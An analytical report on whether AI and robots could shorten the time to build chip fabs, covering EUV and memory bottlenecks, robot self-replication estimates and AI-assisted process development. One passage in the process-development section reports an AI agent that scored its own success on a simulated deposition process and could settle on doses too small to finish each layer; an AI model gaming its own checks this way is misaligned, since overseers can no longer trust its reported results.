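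Chipmakers can also use fewer EUV exposures per wafer. Some layers have patterns too fine for one exposure, so the fab prints them in two. Applied Materials, another toolmaker, developed a machine that reshapes the pattern after the first exposure, so these layers don't need a second. The company estimated that this would save a fab making 100,000 wafers a month $250 million in equipment per layer, although SemiAnalysis disagreed with its numbers.

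A more drastic option is to do without EUV. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of a longer wavelength, but they can print fine patterns in several exposures, with extra etching and deposition in between. Chinese companies make 7-nanometre chips this way, using ASML's DUV machines. The extra steps lengthen the wafer cycle time and create more chances for defects. The supply of DUV machines is also limited. ASML can make about 130 a year of its most advanced type and plans to expand that capacity at the same 30 percent rate as for EUV.

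Dwarkesh Patel suggested that older fabs might still add 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips, because Nvidia's B100 is only about three times faster than the older, 7-nanometre A100 when both use the same number format. Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much larger, because AI models run on many chips at once and moving data between chips is slow. He said, for example, that performance on certain models differs roughly twentyfold between two Nvidia generations, Hopper and Blackwell.

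Patel's example is weaker than it sounds because, as he says himself, Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node. Most of the difference between them therefore came from chip design and networking, and AI could apply some of those improvements to older nodes. Patel accepts this but says other improvements depend on fitting more onto each chip. He also agrees that companies may turn to older nodes if they need computing power badly enough. They would get less computing power from each wafer and use more electricity, but they wouldn't have to wait for EUV machines.

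### Memory and packaging

AI processors need large amounts of DRAM, the main type of working memory, much of it in stacks called high-bandwidth memory. Kandek (2026), summarising Patel's figures, gives about 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt and about 61,000 wafers of 3- and 5-nanometre logic. If each of the 55,000 3-nanometre wafers needs 20 EUV exposures, they use 1.1 million of the two million exposures per gigawatt, and memory uses most of the rest. New logic fabs would therefore be of limited use without new memory fabs, which compete with them for the same machines.

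Memory was already scarce in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expected its sales of equipment to memory makers to rise by about 75 percent that year. ASML attributed the growth to new capacity and more EUV and DUV layers per wafer. Memory fabs also take years to build. Micron started construction in Boise, Idaho, in late 2022 and doesn't expect to ship chips from there until mid-2027.

The processors and memory stacks also have to be joined in a single package with very dense wiring between them. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, was the main bottleneck for AI chips in 2023, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a summary of Patel's views. Live in the Future projects that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will reach 130,000 wafers a month by late 2026, but that supply will remain tight through 2027. Packaging patterns are far coarser than those on the chips and don't need EUV machines,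 so with enough money and labour, TSMC and its competitors could probably expand packaging faster than ASML could expand EUV production.

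## Robots that build robots, tools and fabs

Robots that could build a fab in a few months would not shorten the wait for its lithography machines. To shorten that wait, robots would also have to build the toolmakers' plants, make the tools and produce more robots for the work. Analysts use the term "bootstrapping" for a small automated industry growing until it can supply itself. If bootstrapping worked, fab lead times would depend mostly on how fast that industry could copy itself.

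### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises:

- Robots can do all the physical work that people do now.
- They can make more robots.
- The resulting industry can make every tool and material that a fab needs.

Forethought assumes all three in its chip production loop.

The case for expecting capable robots is that existing ones mainly lack good control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. These machines could do skilled work when a person steered them, and an AI that could do every remote job could steer them too.

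*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a reason to expect AI to automate physical work long after cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that engineers have had more trouble getting machines to see, grasp and move than to reason. In the paper's numerical example, AI can take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years, but physical work only after about 92 years.

The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and its gap of about 80 years depends on two assumptions. An hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by only about 22 percent a year. If computing power grew by a factor of 2.2 a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, the gap would shrink to about 20 years. The figure for physical work also looks high, at about 280 times what Binder assumes in his series *The AI Industrial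 Explosion* (2026). Binder's figure relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how robots could build more robots without any single machine having to copy itself. Machines in many factories would each make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole array. It is harder to say whether such an array could also make everything a fab needs.

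### The closure problem

Engineers call a self-copying system closed if it can make all of its own parts. The RepRap, a 3D printer meant to copy itself, is far from closed. Its first version could print half of its plastic parts but none of its metal parts or electronics, according to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016).

Counting parts can make a system look more self-sufficient than it is. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) instead compares the complexity of the machine with that of its starting parts. A robot that bolts together a few ready-made modules has done little of the work if one contains a microprocessor, because most of the effort went into making the chip and building the factory that produced it.

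Chips are also the last thing to be made locally in the lunar industry proposed by Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016). They would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years and have robots build most of the industry there. The robots would make metals, ceramics and plastics early on but import their chips from Earth. They would build lithography machines in the fourth generation of equipment and make their own chips in the fifth.

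Metzger and colleagues note that nearly full closure is much easier than full closure, because chipmaking needs heavy, advanced equipment. But if the industry stopped at nearly full closure, its imports would grow exponentially along with it, and within a few decades launching even tiny chips would become too expensive.

On Earth, a robot industry could buy its missing parts from ordinary suppliers, at least for a while. Suppose each new machine needs one component that the industry can't make, and suppliers deliver M of these a year. If there are N machines, their number can grow by at most a fraction M/N a year, however productive the robots are. With a million components a year, an industry of one million machines could double in a year, but an industry of ten million could grow by only 10 percent. For EUV machines, M/N is currently about a quarter, so robots that could make everything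 else in a fab would reach this limit almost immediately.

### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought divides the growth of automated industry into three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and eventually very small machines build things atom by atom. In the robot stage, the number of robots would at first double in about a year, according to both of Forethought's estimates, which assume today's physical technology and abundant AI to control the robots.

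The first method asks how quickly factories produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value produced per year

US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so the doubling time is 5.4 / 2.6, or about two years. Forethought then divides this by two to four, because superhuman AI would run the factories better, and gets a year or less.

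The essay actually gives both amounts in billions, which must be a mistake. A single leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, and *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using data from the same government agency, puts all private plant, equipment and buildings in the United States at about $27 trillion. The mistake doesn't change the result, because the units cancel. A summary table in the essay also inverts the formulas for both methods. As printed, the first would give about six months instead of two years, but Forethought uses the correct versions in its calculations.

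The doubling time stays close to two years after some obvious corrections. If factories reinvested their output continuously, the new capital would start producing, and the doubling time would fall to 0.693 × 5.4 / 2.6, or 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. Forethought also leaves out human labour, roughly half the cost of making capital goods, but expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this. So the step from two years to one depends on the assumed gain from better management, for which there is no direct evidence.

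The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with excellent AI control, produce twice as much per hour, so it would do work worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought considers this too optimistic. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's production would need its own new factories, and that charge would rise about tenfold. Building the factories quickly would raise it further. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and free cognitive labour then shortens it to about a year or less.

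A worked example shows why the answer ends up near a year. Suppose that $20,000 of the robot's cost is the charge for the factory. With a doubling time of T years, this charge becomes $20,000 × 10/T, while the other $80,000 stays the same. The robot earns $240,000 × T in that time. The two sides balance when

240 × T = 80 + 200/T

which gives a T of about 1.1 years. If the factory's share were $50,000, T would be about 1.6 years.

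*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that investors would rush to finance such profitable machines, so the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings would allow. That growth would still depend on someone being able to make the necessary factories and machine tools.

Forethought puts less weight on the second method and calls the whole essay a rough research note. The essay's main text gives the result as "on the order of a year", but its appendix gives it as "a few years". The difference matters for fabs because a few years is about how long one already takes to build.

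### A check against the whole economy

Manufacturing can't grow on its own, because it needs power stations, mines and construction companies. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes these by using official input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 US industries buys from the others. Binder adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest if they reinvest everything they make. The next table shows his results for factories that run day and night with realistic pauses for maintenance:

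| Included in the calculation | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| Existing capital, with free labour | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers to replace workers | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.0 |
| Average delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for buildings | 1.2 |
| Some output going to consumers | 2.2 |

Each row includes the ones above it. The calculation supports Forethought's estimate of about a year, without assuming better management. Even with average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy would double in about a year and a half, before the allowances for mining and consumption. Builders install materials gradually, so Binder counts the average delay as about half the construction time. A two-year delay therefore corresponds to a four-year project.

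These rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal, according to a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Machinery makes up about 17 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix, compared with 1 percent now. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time after AI can do all human work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

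His tables also contain little information about fabs. They combine thousands of products into broad industries, so EUV machines are grouped with other machinery. They describe the United States as if it did not trade, although it imports complete EUV machines. In effect, the calculation assumes that an ordinary expansion of the machinery industry would supply these machines.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this problem, and one thought leading-edge chips might well become the main bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not in the first. Binder replied that chipmaking is a small share of the capital and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times. He conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industry and that he had not investigated this in detail. The small share of capital is weak reassurance, because a missing component can stop production however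 cheap it is, as in the M/N example.

### Why growth might accelerate

Forethought expects the first doubling in the number of robots to be the slowest, because manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. If robots take half as much effort to make, the same number of robots can make new ones twice as fast. Studies of other industries suggest that production has to double one to ten times before costs halve. Forethought assumes one to five doublings for robots.

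The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that each later one is shorter by a constant percentage:

| Doublings before growth is twice as fast | Years until there are 8 times as many robots | Years until there are 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Growth never speeds up | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Acceleration speeds up the first eightfold increase modestly and later growth much more. Forethought extends the calculation until robots use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would support about 10^14 robots. In its middle case, the doubling time has fallen to a few hours by then. Forethought thinks days or weeks are more realistic, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

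Forethought acknowledges that its calculation uses the learning rate of robots and ignores other physical capital, such as factories, machines and infrastructure. If one of these improved more slowly and had no substitute, it would hold back everything else. Fabs are an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. Chips have the fastest learning rate in Forethought's data, with costs halving after a fifth of a doubling. But that figure comes from Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, so it measures how cheaply fabs make transistors, not how long fabs take to build.

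### Too slow or too fast

Some readers of Forethought's essay thought its forecast was much too slow. They saw no reason to treat the speed at which insects reproduce as a limit, since a superintelligence could look for the fastest possible design, which evolution doesn't do. A superhuman AI might also learn more from each robot it built, so costs would halve after fewer doublings of production. Others expected it to skip large robots and use engineered organisms or molecular machines, which might double in number within days. Forethought has moved somewhat toward faster estimates, and its podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for weekly doubling times.

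*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a more cautious reason to expect faster growth. People designed today's production methods for an economy in which labour is expensive and growth is slow. If labour were free, companies could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner and methods that need more labour but less equipment. Binder's central estimate is that an economy adapted in this way would double every four to eight months.

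Critics who think the estimates are too fast mostly point to physical inputs. Solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an industry that ran on them could hardly double faster than that until the panels improved. Duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, doubles in days, so the limit comes from the technology, not physics. Raw materials would also get more expensive as demand jumped. A reader of Forethought's podcast page added that tooling and supply chains have always been the bottleneck in manufacturing.

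Binder argues that if robots couldn't do one task in 20, moving all workers to that task would let production grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly. But Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people work on EUV optics at Zeiss, and the millions whom robots had replaced elsewhere could not take over such work without long training. AI guidance might help them, as it would on a building site.

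For fabs, the case for slower growth seems stronger in the first few years. The fast estimates either average over the whole economy or depend on technologies that nobody has built, whereas the shortage of EUV machines already exists. Binder's work also shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is, according to the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum.

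### How many robots industry can make

The starting point for any of these doublings is small. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots the world made in 2025:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
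| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The rapid growth in humanoid robot production is a poor guide to future growth because production began from almost nothing. The robots also can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and demand became nearly unlimited.

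Factories would be the first constraint. Building a robot factory takes six to nine months in China with an unlimited budget, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant to make robots takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant.

The next constraint would be precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of these a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output, if no other industry uses any. The supply of a second kind of reducer sets the same limit. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach this limit after two and a half years.

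Reducers are easier to scale up than EUV machines. Reducer manufacturers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need cleanrooms, and Chinese companies are already expanding fast. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck.

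These figures are conservative for a world with superhuman AI because they are based on the assumption that human engineers and managers run the whole expansion and robots don't help build more robots. Denain and Rivière expect robots' help to matter eventually, but only after companies have deployed large numbers of capable robots.

Fab construction needs few robots by comparison. Building a leading-edge fab in six months would take about 8,000, so the humanoids made in 2025 would be enough for two sites if they could do the work. The 1.5 million that industry might make in 2030 would be enough for nearly 190, but ASML's planned output of EUV machines for 2028 would equip only three to six new medium-sized logic fabs. The robot doubling time therefore matters little for the first fabs that robots build. It matters more whether robots can do the most delicate work at the toolmakers and their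 suppliers, where the workforces are small and the skills are rare.

### Converting the car industry

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Davidson on his takeoff model, has suggested a much faster start. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he compared the industrial robot industry, which makes hundreds of thousands of machines a year, with the car industry, which makes more than 60 million. If car factories switched to making robots and produced the same total weight, they could make about a billion human-sized robots a year.

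His precedent is the Second World War, when American factories switched to military production over several years without AI. Superhuman AI could plan the conversion and guide workers through headsets. Most people in rich countries don't do manual work all day, so billions of underused hands would be available to build the first robots.

However, weight is probably the wrong measure of how many humanoids converted car plants could make. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, close to the 0.1 vehicles that car plants make. If floor space set the limit, the converted car industry would make about 54 million humanoids a year, not a billion. Making a billion would also require about 2,000 times the current output of planetary reducers. AI could improve factory layouts and design robots with fewer gears, but to reach a billion a year in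 the same floor space, it would have to raise output per square foot almost 20-fold.

The robots would also need chips for the AI that controls them. On Binder's assumptions, a server with eight AI processors could control 30 robots. Ten million robots would then need 2.7 million processors, well below the tens of millions of advanced graphics processors that Shulman says fabs make each year. A billion robots would need 270 million. Existing fabs could therefore supply a growing robot industry for some time, but at the scale Shulman describes, further growth would depend on new fabs.

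Shulman concludes that the robots' doubling time would start below a year and fall to a few months. A $50,000 robot that did the work of several factory workers would pay for itself within months. He distinguishes this financial return from physical reproduction, in which the machines have to make all their own parts and build new factories. Doubling everything in one year would raise the capital cost about tenfold, for the same reason as in Forethought's second method. But he expects mass production, better technology and the end of wages to cut other costs by a similar factor.

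The savings are his own judgment, and they are more plausible for robots than for fab tools, because car factories already mass-produce the kinds of metal parts, motors and electronics that robots need. A converted car plant would be of little use for making EUV mirrors, which nobody mass-produces.

### What robots would change inside a fab

Robots would make less difference in a working fab than on the construction site. Machines already move the wafers, so people's remaining physical work is mostly maintaining the tools. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* reports a shortage of technicians for this work and suggests that AI could relieve the shortage by training more people, even without capable robots.

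Robots could reduce tool downtime by always being on hand for repairs. Suppose a tool is down 10 percent of the time, and half of that is spent waiting for a technician. Removing the wait would raise the tool's availability from 90 to 95 percent. If the tool were the fab's bottleneck, the fab could make almost 6 percent more wafers. If the fab instead kept its output the same, queues would shrink. A tool that had been busy for 85 percent of its available time would then be busy for 80.5 percent, and by FabTime's formula, with V at 0.5, wafer cycle time would fall by about a fifth. Shorter breakdowns would also make the flow of wafers more regular, which would reduce cycle time further.

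Replacing technicians with robots would leave much of the time a repair takes unchanged, because after opening a vacuum chamber a robot would also have to clean it, pump the air out, bring it back to a steady temperature and run test wafers. Robots might reduce contamination, since people shed skin and fibres, but sealed containers already protect the wafers for most of their journey through the fab. The robots would also need sealed joints, because moving parts give off particles and lubricant.

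Repair work is also hard to automate. Each of the many kinds of tool has its own faults, often in cramped places designed for human hands. Binder argues that production needs dexterity largely because people designed it around human workers. Toolmakers could put the parts that wear out into modules that a simple robot arm can swap out for repair elsewhere. But changing a working tool can affect the chips, so the chipmaker would have to qualify the new version first.

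AI-controlled robots would probably help most when a chipmaker opened many fabs at once. A technician needs years to become an expert on one kind of tool, and a shortage of skilled installers delayed TSMC's first fab in Arizona. Once an AI had learned to install and repair one kind of tool, it could control every robot that worked on that kind of tool. The chipmaker could then staff ten new fabs as easily as one, although each would still have to wait for its own tools and test wafers.

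## AI in developing new chip processes and materials

A chipmaker that opened ten fabs at once would copy one proven process into all of them, so its engineers would only have to match the new tools to the old ones. Developing a new node takes much longer, because engineers first have to work out which transistor to build, what to make it from and how to fit it into the rest of the process. AI could speed up this work considerably, but a fab would open sooner only if the process would otherwise have been ready later than the building and tools.

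### How engineers develop a node

Development begins with pathfinding, in which engineers compare possible transistor structures, materials and ways of printing the patterns. They then combine their choices into one working sequence, a task called process integration. This is difficult because each step affects the others. For example, even an excellent film is useless if the heat needed to deposit it ruins the layers underneath.

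To find the remaining faults, engineers make test vehicles, which are chips designed for diagnosis rather than sale. Many contain large memory circuits, like the one on TSMC's A14 test wafers, because the address of a failed memory cell shows where the fault is. During qualification, engineers check that the process meets its targets for yield and reliability. The stages overlap, and a late failure can force engineers to revisit an earlier choice.

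| Stage | Mostly computation | Needs wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinding | Simulating materials, transistors and circuits | Sample films and single transistors |
| Process integration | Modelling the structure after each step | Short loops and full runs |
| Test vehicles | Designing the chips and masks, analysing faults | Full runs, repeated many times |
| Qualification | Statistics | Chips from several production lots, then ageing tests |

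### The Lam Research experiment

Much of the wafer work consists of tuning recipes, which are a tool's settings, such as pressure, power and gas flow. Engineers try different recipes until one gives the right result. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition tools, compared how cheaply people and algorithms could find such a recipe. According to the paper, nearly half of the hundreds of steps in chipmaking use complex plasma processes. Engineers typically develop such a process by trying about a hundred of the trillions of possible recipes, at more than $1,000 a try.

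The researchers turned one of these steps, etching a deep hole in silicon dioxide, into a game. Players wrote recipes by choosing 11 settings, and a simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 to test, and each batch of recipes tested together cost another $1,000. The player who met all the targets for the least money won. A random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of success.

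Three senior and three junior process engineers, all with doctorates, took part. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them met the targets for $105,000.

The researchers then ran three Bayesian optimisation algorithms 100 times each. These algorithms use past trials to estimate how the settings affect the result, then pick a new trial that looks either promising or informative. They began with 32 random recipes and no information about etching. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the losing runs continue, and it eventually met the targets at a cost of $739,000.

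The algorithms did much better when they took over from the best engineer. They received the engineer's first trials and a narrower range for each setting:

| Algorithm | Runs that beat the engineer, starting alone | Runs that beat the engineer, after an early handover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 43% |
| 3 | 11% | 42% |

A somewhat later handover worked best. The median total cost with the third algorithm was then $52,000, including what the engineer had already spent. The total rose again if the engineer continued for longer.

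The combination did best because the engineer and the algorithm were good at different parts of the job. The engineer knew roughly how plasma behaves and could rule out most recipes without trying them. A random recipe from the narrower range was 90 times as likely to succeed as one from the full range. The algorithm was more useful close to the target, where correcting one measurement often spoils another. Engineers changed only one or two settings in 95 percent of their choices, whereas the algorithms changed many at once.

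The cheaper method isn't necessarily faster. The engineers tried an average of four recipes per batch, so $105,000 would pay for about 21 batches, while the algorithms tried one recipe at a time. For $52,000, the combination of engineer and algorithm could have run between 10 batches, if the engineer did nearly all the work, and 26, if the algorithm did. An algorithm that proposed several recipes at once could also save time.

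A chipmaker in a hurry would value the time saved far more than the money. If a new node needed 500 recipes and each cost $53,000 less to develop, the saving would be $26.5 million, just over 0.1% of the cost of a leading-edge fab.

### What a simulated process leaves out

The researchers used a simulator partly because variation in real wafers and tools would have made it hard to compare the players. But coping with this variation is a large part of an engineer's job. The simulator also reproduced real etching results only qualitatively. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the abstract of a talk about the study, describes the simulator as "not precisely predictive".

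A real recipe has to work evenly across the whole wafer, keep working as the tool wears and leave a surface on which the next layer will form properly. The game tested none of this. Any simulator can show only the effects that its programmers included, so engineers would have to process real wafers to discover that an etching gas reacts unexpectedly with a new material.

AI can also exploit gaps in a simulator or a badly chosen goal. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an AI agent tuned a simulated process for depositing films one atomic layer at a time. The agent scored its own success and could settle on doses too small to complete each layer.

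A superhuman AI would start with far more knowledge than the algorithms in the Lam experiment. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with prior knowledge could take over earlier, but they argued that tuning would always need new data close to the target, where complicated interactions between settings determine the result. If they are right, better AI would reduce the number of trials but not eliminate them.

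### Experiments on real tools

Since then, researchers have tried similar methods on real tools. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used an industrial machine that cuts finished wafers into separate chips with a laser. Their algorithm chose 11 settings, and a technician ran the trials and measured the results. They then compared several recipes on production wafers:

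| Recipe | Wafers per hour | Met the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe for other products | 3.70 | No, half of the cuts were chipped |
| Standard recipe, adjusted by an engineer | 3.01 | Yes |
| Algorithm's overall choice | 3.25 | Yes |
| Algorithm's choice when told to favour speed | 3.34 | No, 16% had cracked corners |
| Algorithm's overall choice, adjusted by an engineer | 4.03 | Yes |

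As in the Lam experiment, the best result came from an algorithm and an engineer together, though here the algorithm went first. The search took about three weeks and used four wafers. An engineer usually needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the algorithm saved expert labour but did not clearly save calendar time. The algorithm correctly predicted that the fourth recipe would be fast, but the researchers found the cracks only when they cut a wafer.

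Penkov and colleagues gave a language model more of the engineer's work. They asked an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, to make X-ray mirrors from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. EUV lithography machines use mirrors of the same general type. The agent wrote recipes for a machine that knocks atoms off a block of material and deposits them as a film.

Based on the laboratory's records, the deposition times should have produced layers within about half a percent of the right thickness, but the first mirror was 20 percent off. The agent then received measurements of its mirrors, and the error fell to 2.3 percent after the first round of feedback and 0.8 percent after the second, well inside the 3 percent limit the researchers had set beforehand.

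The agent still needed a lot of help. The researchers amended its instructions seven times, and a person entered all the measurements. The researchers never made a mirror from a human-written recipe for comparison, so we can't tell whether a person would have started with the same error. In one software fault, the machine accepted a command to a power supply and then silently discarded it, so the agent could not tell that the power was still off. In a fab full of different tools, AI agents would have to cope with many such faults.

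### Where computation helps most

AI and faster computers can speed up the purely computational work much more. One of the largest tasks is computational lithography. Light blurs patterns that are close to its wavelength in size, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to make the printed pattern correct. Calculating a set of masks can take 30 million hours or more of processor time, according to eeNews Europe.

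*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's software makes this calculation more than 50 times faster. The researchers used some of the saved computing time for more careful corrections, then printed the patterns at imec, a Belgian research centre. Compared with conventional methods, the range of focus and exposure settings that gave acceptable results was 35 percent larger, and errors in edge position were 19 percent smaller. These printed results are stronger evidence than a simulation, although most of the researchers work for Nvidia.

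TSMC's reported gains are much smaller than Nvidia's 2024 claim that 350 of its systems could replace 40,000 conventional ones. Nvidia's 2026 announcement gives an improvement of only 20 to 50 percent in cost effectiveness or cycle time at TSMC, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Now Pays Its Biggest Customer NVIDIA*. The 2026 figure is for the same cost of ownership, so it probably measures what TSMC gets for its money, whereas the 2024 claim compares numbers of machines with very different prices.

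Even very fast mask calculations would shorten node development only modestly, because engineers would still have to wait for wafers. NVIDIA says that masks that used to take two weeks to calculate can now be ready overnight. If the 60-day learning cycle in the earlier example also included two weeks of mask calculations, it would take 74 days. Cutting the calculations to one day would shorten it to 61 days, or by 18 percent. Cycles that reuse existing masks wouldn't get any shorter.

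AI can also improve the corrections themselves. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise the rules for distorting mask patterns. On 20 small test layouts with ten trials each, it reduced the average worst error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres in one layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 in another. Bayesian optimisation reduced the errors only to 17.9 and 21.8, because it could adjust existing settings but not write new rules for awkward shapes. However, the layouts came from a free 45-nanometre design kit, and the researchers simulated the printing. Rules for a leading-edge process would have to account for many more interactions.

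The most ambitious proposal is to do nearly all development in simulation. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* suggests that engineers could eventually use wafers only occasionally, to calibrate and check their models. This seems most realistic where scientists already understand the physics well, as in optics. Plasma and surface chemistry are harder to simulate. TSMC can now run some chemistry simulations 50 times faster, according to Wccftech. Speed alone doesn't make a simulation more accurate, but it lets engineers run more detailed ones.

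### Self-driving laboratories and disputed discoveries

During pathfinding, engineers also look for better materials. In a self-driving laboratory, AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, day and night. The best-known example is A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic compounds from powders. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made about 40 new compounds in 17 days.

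Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new. A-Lab identified its products from how they scattered X-rays, and the critics considered its automatic analysis unreliable. They also said the predictions assumed that each element had its own place in the crystal. Elements often share places at random, and many of the supposedly new materials were probably known compounds in which elements do this. The A-Lab paper's title originally referred to "novel materials". A reference list in *Self-Building Labs* (2026) gives it as "inorganic materials", which suggests that the researchers or the journal have since dropped the claim of novelty.

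A similar dispute followed Google DeepMind's announcement in 2023 that its AI had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them likely to be stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Both disputes show how easily claimed discoveries can outnumber those anyone has checked. They don't show that automated discovery can't work, and better AI should make fewer such mistakes.

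A new material made as a powder also needs much more work before it can be used in a chip. Engineers have to deposit it as an even film a few nanometres thick, at a temperature the rest of the wafer can withstand, and etch it without damaging the surrounding material. Lam Research signed an agreement in 2026 with the French institute CEA-Leti to speed up this kind of work by studying how new materials behave in complex device structures. The agreement covers specialty chips, not leading-edge processors.

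### How hafnium reached the transistor

Hafnium-based insulators show how long it can take to bring a new material from the laboratory to production. A transistor switches on and off when the voltage on its gate changes. For decades, chipmakers separated the gate from the silicon underneath with a film of silicon dioxide. By the early 2000s, this film was only about 1.2 nanometres thick, or roughly five atoms, and too much current leaked through it. A hafnium-based insulator could be thicker and leak less while giving the gate the same control over the transistor.

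Researchers had been looking for a replacement for silicon dioxide as the gate insulator since the 1990s. Hafnium oxide was already a well-known compound, but it was hard to make it work in a transistor. With the usual silicon gate, defects where the two materials met made the transistor hard to switch, and vibrations in the new insulator slowed down the electrons. Metal gates solved these problems, but engineers needed different metals for the two types of transistor on a chip. The metals also couldn't withstand the heat of later steps, so Intel reordered its process to add them after the hottest steps.

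| Intel's progress | Date | Months since the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Announces working transistors with the new materials | November 2003 | 0 |
| Announces 45-nanometre test memory chips | January 2006 | 26 |
| Announces working processors | January 2007 | 38 |
| Begins selling the processors | November 2007 | 48 |

Four years passed after Intel knew which materials to use. An AI that had suggested hafnium oxide in 1995 would have saved little time, because the compound was never hard to find. An AI that could have predicted the defects, chosen the metals and worked out the new order of steps might have saved years. It would still have needed wafers to check that the solutions worked together.

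### Would faster development open fabs sooner?

Intel started building a fab for its 45-nanometre process before the process was finished. It announced Fab 32 in Arizona in July 2005, and the fab began making 45-nanometre chips in October 2007. If AI had halved the four years of development, the process would have been ready in late 2005, a few months after the announcement. Intel could have used it in its development fab in Oregon, but volume production would have had to wait for Fab 32 unless Intel had started building it earlier.

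Chipmakers can generally develop a process and build the fab in parallel, so whichever takes longer determines the total time. Suppose development takes 48 months and a Taiwanese builder needs 19 months to hand over the fab. If both start together, cutting development to 24 months saves 24 months. Cutting it again to 12 months saves only another five, because the fab isn't ready until month 19. Faster development saves no time for a fab that copies an existing process.

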